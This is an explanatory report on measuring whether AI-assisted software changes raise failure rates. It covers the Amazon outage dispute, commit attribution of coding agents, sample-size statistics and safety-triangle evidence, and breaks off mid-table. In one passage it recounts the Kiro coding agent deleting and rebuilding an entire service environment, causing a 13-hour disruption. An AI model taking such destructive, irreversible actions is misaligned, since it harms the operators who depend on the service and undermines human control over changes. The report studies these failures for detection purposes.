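# Detecting a Rise in Small, Ordinary-Looking Failures Caused by AI

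## Why a rising failure rate can go unnoticed

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to write software or advise on decisions tend to watch for spectacular errors, such as an AI system wiping a database. Harm can also come from errors that people have always made, such as a wrong setting, a missing check or an out-of-date price on a web page. If these errors become somewhat more common once AI does part of the work, the organisation has more failures, but none of them looks new. Detecting the rise requires counting errors and comparing their rates. Most of the methods for this are older than the AI tools and come from factory quality control, medical error reporting and research into where software bugs originate.

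### The dispute at Amazon

In March 2026 the problem turned into a public dispute over Amazon. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage during which shoppers could not check out or see prices. The Financial Times saw the briefing note for an internal engineering meeting about the outages. According to the newspaper's account, relayed in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each did wide damage, and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. The newspaper saw two versions of the note. The earlier one named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before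 the meeting.

Amazon replied in a blog post that the incidents were "separate, unrelated operational issues" and that none involved AI-written code. It said only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed even that incident on its own systems, which had let one user's error spread further than it should have. The company also denied a report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

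The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because the note was about AI-*assisted* changes and Amazon's denial is about AI-*written* code. An AI-assisted change is a change to software or to a decision in which an AI system produced some or all of the content. The wiki incident arguably qualifies, since the tool supplied the substance of what the engineer then did, although no AI-written code went live. Other evidence is harder to reconcile with Amazon's version. Business Insider, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, reported that an internal review of a March 2 incident named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors. Customers had seen wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders. This may be the same incident that Amazon conceded.

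Outsiders who count AI incidents have to choose between conflicting accounts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of such incidents. Its entry *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that attributes multiple severe outages to AI-assisted code, while Amazon attributes one.

### Three questions in one argument

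Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether Amazon's failure rate rose, whether AI-assisted changes fail more often than other changes, and, if they do, whether AI is the reason.

The phrase "trend of incidents" suggests that the rate rose. Four severe incidents in a week would be a rise only if Amazon usually has fewer, and neither side gave the usual number. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, is scathing about Amazon's public relations but still doubts that the outages were unusually frequent or severe, because "every large company has bad weeks".

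In February, after an earlier report about its cloud division, Amazon told a technology news site that it had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools". It stood by the statement in March but provided no data, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. This is weak assurance, because a company would see no such evidence if its AI-assisted changes were as safe as its other changes, but also if it had never tracked the two separately.

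Layoffs are another possible cause besides AI. Amazon cut around 30,000 corporate jobs in late 2025 and early 2026, including engineers. Sawers (2026) reported in *A ‘high blast radius’* that James Gosling, who created Java and used to work at Amazon's cloud division, blamed "ridiculous engineering layoffs" together with "hype-driven technology choices". Layoffs could raise the failure rate of every change, in which case the overall rate would rise even though AI-assisted changes were no worse than others. If the most short-staffed teams also rely most on AI, their AI-assisted changes will fail more often because of understaffing, and AI would appear to be the cause in a simple comparison between teams.

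Conversely, AI-assisted changes might fail more often while the company's overall failure rate stays flat, because better testing elsewhere has offset the increase.

### Failures, near misses and exposure

A failure is an outcome that the organisation counts as bad: an outage, a defect, a rollback (undoing a change after release) or, in a hospital, harm to a patient. A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but didn't, either because somebody caught it or by luck. In December 2025, engineers in Amazon's cloud division let Kiro, an AI coding assistant, change a cost-calculation service. Kiro deleted the service's whole environment and rebuilt it, causing a disruption that took roughly 13 hours to resolve, by Sawers's account. If a second engineer had read the plan and stopped it, the same error would have been a near miss. An organisation that records only failures cannot tell when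 its reviewers start having to catch more errors.

Exposure is the number of opportunities for failure, such as changes shipped or patients treated. Dividing failures by exposure gives the failure rate. The usual measure for software is the change failure rate, the share of deployed changes that cause a failure needing repair.

People often argue from counts alone, and the outages of November 2026 show the problem with doing so. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) listed nine prominent outages between November 12 and 17, at organisations including Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, attributed the disruptions to companies patching security holes "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, 2026). AI models had found thousands of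 those holes in the preceding months. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to data cited in *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026).

If each patch carried the same risk as before, twenty times as many patches would cause twenty times as many failed patches, with no rise in the failure rate. Haste may well have also raised the rate, as some specialists argued, but a count of outages cannot separate the two effects. It is also uncertain whether patching caused most of the outages, since Hochstein found explicit reporting of vulnerability patching for only one of the nine, at the National Security Agency.

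Other published figures have the same defect. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, cites a tracker that lists 63 significant outages at four large cloud and network companies since 2020. There were about seven a year through 2025, then 19 in less than eleven months of 2026. The increase may be alarming, but the companies probably also shipped far more changes in 2026, and nobody has estimated how many. Downdetector, a website where users report that a service is not working, logged 6.4 million US reports in the worst week of November. Its research chief nevertheless saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend, as Gioino reported in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (2026). User reports measure how many people noticed an outage, so one failure at Microsoft can produce more reports than hundreds of failures elsewhere.

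### Four more failures a week

Dividing failures by exposure gives a rate that still varies by chance. A company that ships 2,000 software changes a week, half of them AI-assisted, should expect 40 failures a week if 2% of all changes fail. It will seldom get exactly 40, for the same reason that 100 tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly 50 heads.

The standard deviation measures the typical size of this scatter. For *n* changes that each fail independently with probability *p*, it is the square root of *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*):

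√(2,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 6.3

The weekly count typically differs from its average of 40 by about six. Roughly two weeks in three will have between 34 and 46 failures, and about 95% of weeks will have between 28 and 52, even if the quality of the work stays the same. Real failures also tend to cluster, because one bad release can break several things at once, and this makes the actual variation wider.

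Now let the AI-assisted changes fail at 2.4% instead of 2%, while the others stay as they were.

| | Changes a week | Failure rate | Expected failures a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 2.0% | 20 |
| AI-assisted | 1,000 | 2.4% | 24 |
| All changes | 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

AI-assisted changes have become a fifth more likely to fail, raising the company's average weekly total from 40 failures to 44. That increase is less than two-thirds of a standard deviation. At the old rate, more than a quarter of weeks have 44 or more failures by chance, and at the new rate about three in ten still have 40 or fewer. Someone who compared one week from before the rise with one from after it would find fewer failures in the later week about three times in ten.

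The extra four failures a week add up to about 200 over a year, but a manager looking only at last week's total would not see them. Weekly totals of 37 and 49 are both ordinary at either rate, yet a manager might be relieved by the first and call a meeting about the second. Control charts, which plot a measure against limits that chance alone would rarely cross, exist partly to stop people reacting to this kind of variation. Growth can also raise the total to 44 without any change in the failure rate, since the company would expect that many failures if it shipped 2,200 changes a week and 2% of them failed.

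### Why incident reviews do not find the rise

Most organisations learn from failures by reviewing them one at a time. Engineers work out what happened, repair it and try to stop it from happening again, and the method does this well. For example, Microsoft (2026) published a detailed post-incident report on the outage that disrupted its email service on November 12. A hidden defect in Windows made servers unresponsive under heavy load. It caused the outage when three conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft judged that the combination would have been within normal operating limits without the defect. Woodruff notes that a fix in July had introduced the defect, which then caused no harm for more than three months.

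Microsoft can use an account like that to repair the defect and look for others like it. But the investigation, however careful, can't show whether such defects are more common than a year ago, because that depends on all the other changes Microsoft shipped.

Suppose the company in the example reviews all 44 of its failures in a typical week and labels them all correctly. Twenty-four involve AI-assisted changes. At the old rate there would have been 20, and nothing distinguishes the extra four from the rest. Each of the 24 has its own ordinary explanation. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to a misconfigured role, a mistake that engineers could equally make by hand or with a tool without AI. The same could be true of all 24 failures even if AI-assisted changes were failing a fifth more often than other changes.

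Incidents can also be correctly called "separate" and "unrelated" while their rate rises, as in the arithmetic above, which assumes that every failure is independent of the others. Kitson reports that Clayton told a congressional committee there was no evidence of a link between the November outages. This may be consistent with his remark about patching, because unconnected incidents can still become more numerous for a common reason.

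Reviews also leave out the changes that worked, so they are not enough to tell whether AI-assisted changes fail more often than others. In the example, AI-assisted changes account for 24 of 44 failures, or 55%, but only half of all changes, so they are failing more often than the rest. If AI had helped with 60% of the changes, the incident reports would be identical, but the same 24 failures would come from 1,200 changes, a rate of 2.0%, against 2.5% for the remaining 800.

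*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging software. Of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies, 81% said that their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Without a comparison, this figure can't show whether the failure rate has risen. If the company in the example counted every failed AI-assisted change as such an incident, it would almost certainly join the 81% in its first week, whether those changes failed at 2.4%, 2% or 1%.

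Amazon's defence has the same gap. One AI-related incident out of four would be a low share if AI tools were used for most of that week's changes, but a high share if they were used for only a few. Neither the company's statement nor the press accounts of the internal note give the proportion of changes that involved AI tools. With only four incidents, chance could also have produced almost any split.

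## Recording which changes AI helped to make

To compare the failure rates of AI-assisted and other changes, a company has to know which group each change belongs to, including the great majority that never fail. Most software teams keep their history in Git, a version control system that stores each saved change, or commit, with its author's name and email address, a message and the lines that changed. Git has no field for AI involvement, so anyone counting AI-assisted commits afterwards must rely on the incomplete traces that AI tools leave in the other fields.

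### The traces AI tools leave

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) sorts the traces that coding agents leave in commits into four types. Coding agents are AI systems that edit files, run tests and finish a task with little human input. Some, such as the open-source agent OpenHands, commit under a bot account with its own name and email address. Others mark the commit message. Replit, an app-building service, writes "Generated by Replit", and Anthropic's Claude Code adds a co-author line that names Claude. Aider, a tool that runs in a terminal, adds "(aider)" to the developer's name. A search for that tag found 25,215 commits by 355 developers.

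The fourth type is a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions for a tool. It shows that someone set the tool up, but not which commits the tool wrote, as Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. By December 2024, GitHub Copilot's instruction file was in 92,276 projects, but fewer than 0.5% of commits carried any mark of Copilot. Khosravani and Mockus later found 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, and 63.6% of them also had at least one commit marked as Claude's. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) reports a similar share for five tools, 72% (3,392 of 4,738 projects). Developers on the remaining projects may have stopped using the tool, or they may use it every day with the marks switched off.

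### How traces vanish, and how false ones appear

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) drew on a list of traces left by more than 50 coding agents and noted that users can disable all of these traces in the settings.

Traces of AI help also get lost by accident. Developers usually work on a separate branch of the code and then open a pull request, a proposal to add the branch's commits to the main version. Many teams accept it with a squash merge, which replaces all of those commits with a single new one. If an agent made five commits and a person made three, the main version gets one commit with one message. According to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), whether the co-author lines survive depends on how the new message is put together.

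Marks can also be false, because Git does not check who wrote a co-author line. In April 2026 Microsoft changed a default in its code editor, VS Code, so that the editor credited Copilot on any commit involving AI. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft!* reports that the line also appeared on commits by people who had turned the AI features off. The editor added the line after the developer had finished the message, so nobody could catch it before committing. Microsoft apologised and switched the feature off by default. A company that counted co-author lines that spring could have seen its share of AI-assisted changes jump and then drop, even if nobody had changed how they worked.

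Searching for names also produces errors. Khosravani and Mockus hand-checked 16 commits found by searching for the author name "Claude", and 12 were false matches, mostly people called Claude. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) avoids searching account names for the names of AI vendors, because a human employee's account may end in "-openai".

### A census of 180 million repositories

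Khosravani and Mockus measured how much each kind of trace misses. They searched three snapshots, from December 2024 to April 2026, of World of Code, a research archive of more than 180 million public code repositories. In the October 2025 snapshot, they found 28,154 commits made by Claude Code's bot account. When they added commits with Claude's signature in the message, the total rose to 850,157. The bot account, which they describe as the signal most adoption studies use, accounted for 3.3% of that total, and for 4.0% of the 886,122 commits found in the April 2026 snapshot.

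They also labelled nearly 500 matches by hand to estimate precision, the share of matches that are correct.

| Trace | Precision, October 2025 | Precision, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% (of 92) | 100% (of 92) |
| Message signature | 75.0% (of 80) | 90.5% (of 95) |
| Tag in author's name | 78.9% (of 38) | 86.8% (of 38) |
| Configuration file | not checked | 92.0% (of 50) |

These samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 75.0% figure runs from 64.5% to 83.2%. Part of the improvement in message signatures came from a better search pattern for Replit. Without Replit, the improvement is from 77.6% to 86.2%.

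The paper calls its combined count a lower bound on Claude Code's activity, which isn't strictly right because some of the matches are false. Even if a quarter of the signature matches were wrong, the corrected total would still be more than twenty times the bot-account count, so the main finding holds.

Recall, the share of all AI-assisted commits that a search finds, is unknown. Measuring it would require commits whose origin is known, but in a public repository, a commit not marked as AI-assisted may still have been made with AI help.

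The number of changes attributed to each agent also depends on whether one searches pull requests or commits. AIDev, a separate dataset, lists 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. OpenAI's Codex accounts for 814,522 of them, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. Claude Code has only 5,137 pull requests in AIDev, but they found 850,157 of its commits. They attribute the difference to how people use the tools: Codex runs in the cloud and its work arrives through squash-merged pull requests, which erase the attribution, whereas Claude Code commits directly. Their commit search found Codex in only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev recorded it, and AIDev missed 79% of the repositories where their search found Claude Code.

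They describe the two populations as nearly disjoint, which fits Codex and Claude Code better than it fits Devin, an agent that makes both pull requests and direct commits. Of Devin's 4,747 repositories in AIDev, 3,657 also appeared in the commit search. The kind of work Devin did also differed by route. New features made up 45% of its classifiable pull requests but 21% of its direct commits, while fixes made up 27% and 46%. If new features break more often than fixes do, a failure rate for "Devin's changes" would depend on which route the labels came from. The census's comparison of AI and human defects relies on labels of this kind.

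A company can choose its tools and enforce their settings, so its labels can be more complete than those in open source. It still has to deal with squash merges and mixed authorship. Any AI-assisted change that loses its label is counted in the comparison group, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups.

### Degrees of assistance

Even complete records would not settle what counts as AI-assisted. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines in an open-source media player. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, and the contributor replied that AI tools had only done autocompletion. Even if they had agreed on what the tools did, they could still have disagreed about how to label the change.

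If accepting one autocompleted line makes a change AI-assisted, almost every change at many companies will count, leaving little to compare them with. If only an autonomous agent's commits count, AI drafts that people edited will be recorded as human work, as will the incident at Amazon in which an engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice. Editing is common. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of Claude Code's pull requests in which 45.1% of those accepted had undergone further changes.

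Changing VS Code's threshold for crediting Copilot changes the count of AI-assisted commits, even if the work stays the same. One option credits Copilot for everything, including autocompletion, and another credits it only for chat and agent use. When heise's *WTF* tested version 1.118, the narrower option was the default, although the pull request had set the broader one.

One alternative is to count lines. Git AI, a tool that tracks AI authorship, reports for each commit how many lines AI added, how many of those the developer accepted and how many lines a person added. Line counts are precise but a poor measure of risk, because one wrong AI-written line in a configuration file can take down a service, which 500 lines of tests could not do. A company could instead use six categories based on what the AI did, which are cruder but easier to relate to failures.

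| Category | What the AI did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | A developer corrects a price by hand |
| Advice | Informed a change that a person wrote | An engineer follows an AI tool's reading of a wiki |
| Completion | Finished lines that a person had begun | A developer accepts a suggested loop |
| Draft | Wrote most of the change, which a person then edited | A developer reworks a generated function |
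| Agent | Planned and made the change, which a person at most approved | An agent fixes a bug from a written report |
| Unknown | No reliable record exists | A commit arrives from a laptop without tracking |

A change that fits several categories would go in the one with the most AI involvement. The company could then set the threshold for "AI-assisted" at either the completion or the draft category, and change it later without relabelling anything. With slightly different wording, the categories would also suit decisions outside software, such as a radiologist's report that an AI system drafted.

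Records of AI involvement need to keep "unknown" separate from "none". Public datasets tend to merge them, so a "human" label means only that nobody recognised a sign of AI. Horikawa and colleagues report that 5.0% of a sample of 6,618 AIDev pull requests labelled human contained an explicit agent identifier.

### Guessing afterwards from the code

If the marks are gone, software might still recognise AI's work from its style. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. They used signatures to label the commits of five coding agents, removed the signatures, and trained detectors to tell agent commits from human ones in repositories not used in training.

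Given one random agent commit and one random human commit, the best detector ranked the agent's higher about 86% of the time. It caught half of the agent commits, but 33.2% of the commits it flagged carried agent labels, partly because agents had made only 5.9% of all the commits. The other flagged commits carried human labels, but some may be undisclosed AI work, in which case the true precision is higher.

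The precision is low partly because agent commits are rare, which would not be true at the company in the running example. The published figures imply that the detector wrongly flags about 6% of human commits. If the company made 1,000 AI-assisted changes and 1,000 others each week, the detector would flag roughly 500 AI-assisted changes and 60 others, so nearly nine in ten flags would be right. It would miss the other 500 or so AI-assisted changes.

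The larger difficulty is which 500 it misses, because the detectors relied mostly on message length and the size of the change. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words, against 10 for a human one. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size, their main detector ranked the Claude Code commit higher only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. A company using such a detector would partly be sorting its changes by size, and large changes may well fail more often whoever writes them.

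The detectors' accuracy also changes over time. One that the researchers trained on June 2025 data and did not retrain ranked Copilot's commits correctly 83% of the time in July 2025, 61% in May 2026 and 78% in August 2026. The dip coincided with a period when fewer of Copilot's messages followed its usual template. A chart of the detected share of AI work would have shown changes caused by the template. GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose language model, did about as well as the trained detectors on a smaller sample, so a better model doesn't obviously solve the problem. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detection can help decide which commits to review first but cannot replace a record made at the time.

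### Recording the label while the work is done

Git AI makes such a record by connecting to coding agents, registering which lines each one writes, and storing the result in a note attached to the commit. The weak point is again that Git can replace commits. A squash merge creates a new commit and leaves the old notes behind, according to the documentation of whogitit, a similar tool. Git AI avoids this by recalculating the attribution after each merge, but on GitHub that requires either its product for teams or an extra automated step. Git AI also does not yet track renamed files.

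Records made at the time can also fail without warning. According to Git AI's *Changelog*, updates to Copilot's command-line tool, Codex's desktop app and Cursor, an AI code editor, changed the names of the functions those tools use to edit files. Each update "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI adapted. A sudden fall in the recorded share of AI-assisted changes may therefore mean the tracking has broken. Comparing the labels with the AI vendor's usage figures would help a company catch this.

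Several groups have proposed common formats so that records from different tools can be combined. The best known is Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), published in January as a draft for comment. Each record lists the files in a commit, the ranges of lines that came from AI, the model that produced them and a link to the conversation. It labels each contribution as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The draft leaves open where to store the records and what to do when a merge replaces the commit they refer to.

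Adoption was still early in 2026. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an April entry in its guide to new technology, rated the format "Assess", meaning worth a look, and named Cline, OpenCode and Git AI as early supporters. One of the rival drafts is Morrison's *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, which is one person's proposal and not a standard. It would add lines to the commit message that separate who acted, which bot executed the change and which AI helped draft it. Its digital signature covers the files' content instead of the commit's identity, so attribution can survive a squash merge. A company need not wait for the formats to settle, because the six categories fit in one line of a commit message. An automatic check can reject commits that lack the line, as Horikawa and colleagues suggest for open-source projects.

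Whatever the format, failed and successful changes need labels from the same source. Suppose the company's incident reviewers question the engineers and correctly identify all 24 failures a week that involve AI-assisted changes. But the company counts its AI-assisted changes by their co-author lines, which survive on only 500 of the 1,000 made each week. Dividing 24 by 500 gives a failure rate of 4.8%, double the true 2.4%, because the company checked the failures for AI use more thoroughly than the other changes.

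### Reasons to leave the label off

A rule that AI-assisted changes need a senior colleague's approval, like the one Amazon denied having, gives developers a reason to leave the label off, because approval may take a day and removing a co-author line takes seconds. It is hard to measure how often people do this, because well-hidden AI use can't be counted. The media-player dispute at least shows that suspicion of AI can get a contribution rejected. The anger at VS Code is weaker evidence, since many complaints were about false credit and a change made without notice.

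If developers hid their use of AI, there would be fewer labelled changes to compare, and AI-assisted work would look safer than it is. Developers have most reason to skip the label when they are in a hurry, so if rushed changes fail more often, the unlabelled group would include many of the riskiest AI-assisted changes. The labelled changes also get the extra review, which should catch some of their errors.

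Developers can also have an incentive to over-report AI's help. Git AI, which is now part of OpenAI, sells dashboards that show managers each team's AI use and the return on it. Where heavy use counts in a developer's favour, developers may label even changes where AI's help was trivial.

Automatic recording reduces the temptation to leave AI help unrecorded, because the developer no longer decides each time whether to record it. Companies could also base extra review on what a change affects, such as payments or access rights, rather than on whether AI helped, so that labeling a change as AI-assisted wouldn't lead to more review.

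Some labels will still be missing, and a company can estimate how many by auditing a random sample. Suppose 900 of the week's 2,000 changes are labelled as AI-assisted. The company randomly picks 200 of the 1,100 unlabelled changes, checks them against the AI tools' logs, asks the developers, and finds that AI assisted with 20. That suggests about 110 labels are missing, so roughly 89% of AI-assisted changes are labelled. Because the company checked only a sample, the true number of missing labels could plausibly be from about 70 to 160.

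## How much data a small increase requires

Once a company has labelled which changes were AI-assisted, it can compare their failure rate with that of other changes. If the true rates are 2.4% and 2%, it will need months of data to distinguish the difference from chance. Before it starts, the company can calculate how many months it will need, using the method medical researchers use to decide how many patients a trial needs.

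### The sample-size formula

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard approximation for comparing two proportions. If both groups are the same size, the number of changes needed in each is:

n = [zα × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + zβ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Term | Meaning | Value in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| p₁, p₂ | The two failure rates | 0.02 and 0.024 |
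| p̄ | The average of the two rates | 0.022 |
| zα | A number set by the significance level | 1.96 for 5% |
| zβ | A number set by the power | 0.842 for 80% |

The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when both groups have the same true failure rate. At the conventional 5% level, one such comparison in twenty gives a false alarm. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. With the conventional 80% power, a company will miss a real rise of that size one time in five.

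The two z-values, 1.96 and 0.842, come from the bell curve. The measured gap between the groups varies by chance around the true gap, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. A measured gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were 1.96 standard errors, about half of all comparisons would fall short of that threshold. If it were 0.842 standard errors larger, only 20% would. The formula gives the number of changes needed to make the standard error small enough that the true gap equals the sum of the two z-values, about 2.8 standard errors.

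When the two rates are close, the two square roots are almost equal and the sum becomes simpler:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.024 × 0.976) ÷ 0.004² ≈ 21,100

The company makes 1,000 changes of each kind a week, so it needs about 21 weeks. It would need 28 weeks for 90% power. The formula assumes that failures are independent, so clustered failures would make the wait longer. It also assumes a single test at the end. Checking every week until a result is significant produces many more false alarms.

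The gap is squared in the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the data required. Telling 2% from 4% takes about 1,140 changes per group, which the company makes in just over a week. A rise in rare failures is much harder to detect. Telling 0.1% from 0.12%, also a rise of a fifth, takes about 431,000 changes per group, which the company would need more than eight years to make.

Someone therefore has to decide how small a rise is worth detecting. Hickey and colleagues point out that a statistician can't make this decision, because it depends on what the difference would mean in practice. In the running example, the question is whether about 200 extra failures a year would matter enough to change how the company uses AI.

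The same calculation can also find the power that a given amount of data provides. With one month of changes, the company would have about a 23% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 2.4%, and with three months about 59%. If a rise of this size had occurred, a company that looked at a single month would miss it more often than not, and could then truthfully say, like Amazon, that it had seen no compelling evidence of a rise.

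Without labels, the company could only compare its overall failure rate before adopting AI (2.0%) with its rate afterward (2.2%). Detecting that difference takes about 81,000 changes, or 40 weeks, in each period. A long and steady record from before adoption would cut the wait afterward to a little over 20 weeks, but anything else that changed in the meantime would also affect the comparison.

### What missing labels cost

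Suppose that half of the AI-assisted changes lose their labels at random and the company counts them as human work. Each week it sees 500 labelled changes, which fail at a rate of 2.4%. Its comparison group contains 1,000 human changes with 20 failures and 500 unlabelled AI-assisted changes with 12, so the group's failure rate is 32 ÷ 1,500, or 2.13%. The measured gap shrinks from 0.40 percentage points to 0.27.

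The groups are now unequal, which calls for a slightly different formula. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, a study of older hospital patients, gives one that divides the comparison group's term by *k*, the ratio between the group sizes. Here *k* is 3, and the number of labelled changes needed is:

n = (0.0213 × 0.9787 ÷ 3 + 0.024 × 0.976) × (2.802 ÷ 0.00267)² ≈ 33,500

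At 500 labelled changes a week, the wait is 67 weeks instead of 21. Having fewer labelled changes would alone lengthen the wait to only about 29 weeks, and the narrower gap accounts for the rest. Waiting longer also doesn't correct the estimate. After 67 weeks the company can be fairly confident that a gap exists, but its best estimate will still be about 0.27 points when the true gap is 0.40.

If the company records "none" for changes it knows to be human and "unknown" for changes whose origin it doesn't know, it can leave the unknown ones out. It then compares 500 labelled AI-assisted changes a week with 1,000 human ones, measures the full gap of 0.40 points, and waits about 33 weeks. Losing fewer labels adds much less delay. If one AI-assisted change in ten is unlabelled and counted as human, the wait grows from 21 weeks to 26.

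Medical trials have the same problem when patients do not get the treatment they were assigned. Hickey and colleagues describe a trial of heart bypass surgery that compared grafts from one chest artery with grafts from two. The investigators expected 25% of the one-artery patients and 20% of the two-artery patients to die within ten years. But 16.4% of the patients assigned to two arteries and 3.9% of those assigned to one did not get their assigned operation. If all these patients had the other operation and died at its expected rate, the gap would shrink from five percentage points to four, and the trial would need over 50% more patients to detect it.

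### When nothing has failed

By the rule of three, if there are no failures in *n* attempts, the upper 95% limit on the true failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. A team that tries an AI agent on 100 changes and sees no failures therefore can't conclude that it is safe, because a failure rate of up to about 3% is still plausible.

The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if each attempt fails independently with probability *p*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. If the agent's true failure rate were 2.4%, the team would still see no failures in 100 changes about 9% of the time.

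The same guide advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for adverse effects, since a count of zero can also mean that nobody has noticed the defects yet. Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups of patients, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A company could apply it separately to its riskiest work. If an agent has made 3,000 changes without a severe outage, the upper limit on the outage rate is 0.1%, but if only 60 of those changes touched the payments system, the limit for payments is 5%.

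In 2016 RAND, a US research organisation, used this kind of reasoning to ask how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, which is the figure the rule of three gives. Susan Paddock, a RAND statistician, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety.

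That now looks too pessimistic for outcomes more common than death. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a comparison covering 7.1 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis. Their rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark, and their rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that over 25.3 million Waymo miles, insurance claims for injury were 92% lower than for the overall driving population and claims for property damage were 88% lower. Both differences were statistically significant.

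Waymo's differences were also very large. For a rare outcome, detecting an 80% fall takes about one twenty-fourth of the data needed to detect a 20% fall. Comparing deaths requires many more miles. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, which would have fallen short of RAND's 275 million even if there had been no deaths.

### Choosing what to count

A company can get enough data sooner by counting something more common than failures. The table assumes that every rate is one-fifth higher for AI-assisted changes than for other changes. The rates for failed tests and reverts (changes that somebody undoes) are invented for illustration.

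| Outcome | Rates compared | Changes per group | Weeks | Events in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed automated test | 20% and 24% | 1,680 | 2 | 740 |
| Revert | 5% and 6% | 8,160 | 8 | 900 |
| Failure | 2% and 2.4% | 21,100 | 21 | 930 |
| Severe outage | 0.1% and 0.12% | 431,000 | 431 | 950 |

Detecting a rise of a fifth takes between 700 and 1,000 events (last column), whatever the event is, so the wait depends mostly on how quickly events accumulate.

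The common events also matter least, and what they indicate about quality can change when AI does the work. An agent that runs the tests and repairs its own mistakes before submitting a change will record few failed tests, even if it leaves more faults that the tests don't cover. Engineers may revert an AI-assisted change sooner than a colleague's because nobody minds the reversal, which would raise the revert rate without any change in quality.

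Hickey and colleagues mention that studies with too few events can also use a composite outcome, which counts several kinds of event together. This works if AI affects all of them in a similar way. But suppose AI doubles the rate of severe outages from 0.1% to 0.2% and leaves reverts at 5%. Detecting the increase from severe outages alone would take about 23,500 changes per group. If reverts and severe outages are combined, with each change counted at most once, the rate rises from 5.1% to 5.2%, and detecting that would take about 767,000 changes per group.

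The company should choose what to count before looking at the results. If it tests four unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and reports whichever is significant, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Do minor events predict serious ones?

Counting reverts or failed tests is a good substitute for counting severe outages only if the two rise together. Safety specialists have argued about a similar assumption since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich published what became known as the safety triangle. Heinrich held that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety programmes later assumed that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so that preventing minor accidents also prevents major ones.

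Nobody can check the original ratio, because Heinrich's data are no longer available. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes a safety consultant, Judith Erickson, who thinks it "questionable" to call the work research. It would be more useful to know whether places with more minor accidents later have more deaths.

In mining, lesser events do predict deaths to some extent. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) studied 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. The study estimated how much each additional lesser event at a mine multiplied the odds of a death there the following year, before and after adjusting for hours worked and the other types of event.

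| Event in the previous year | Odds multiplied by | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
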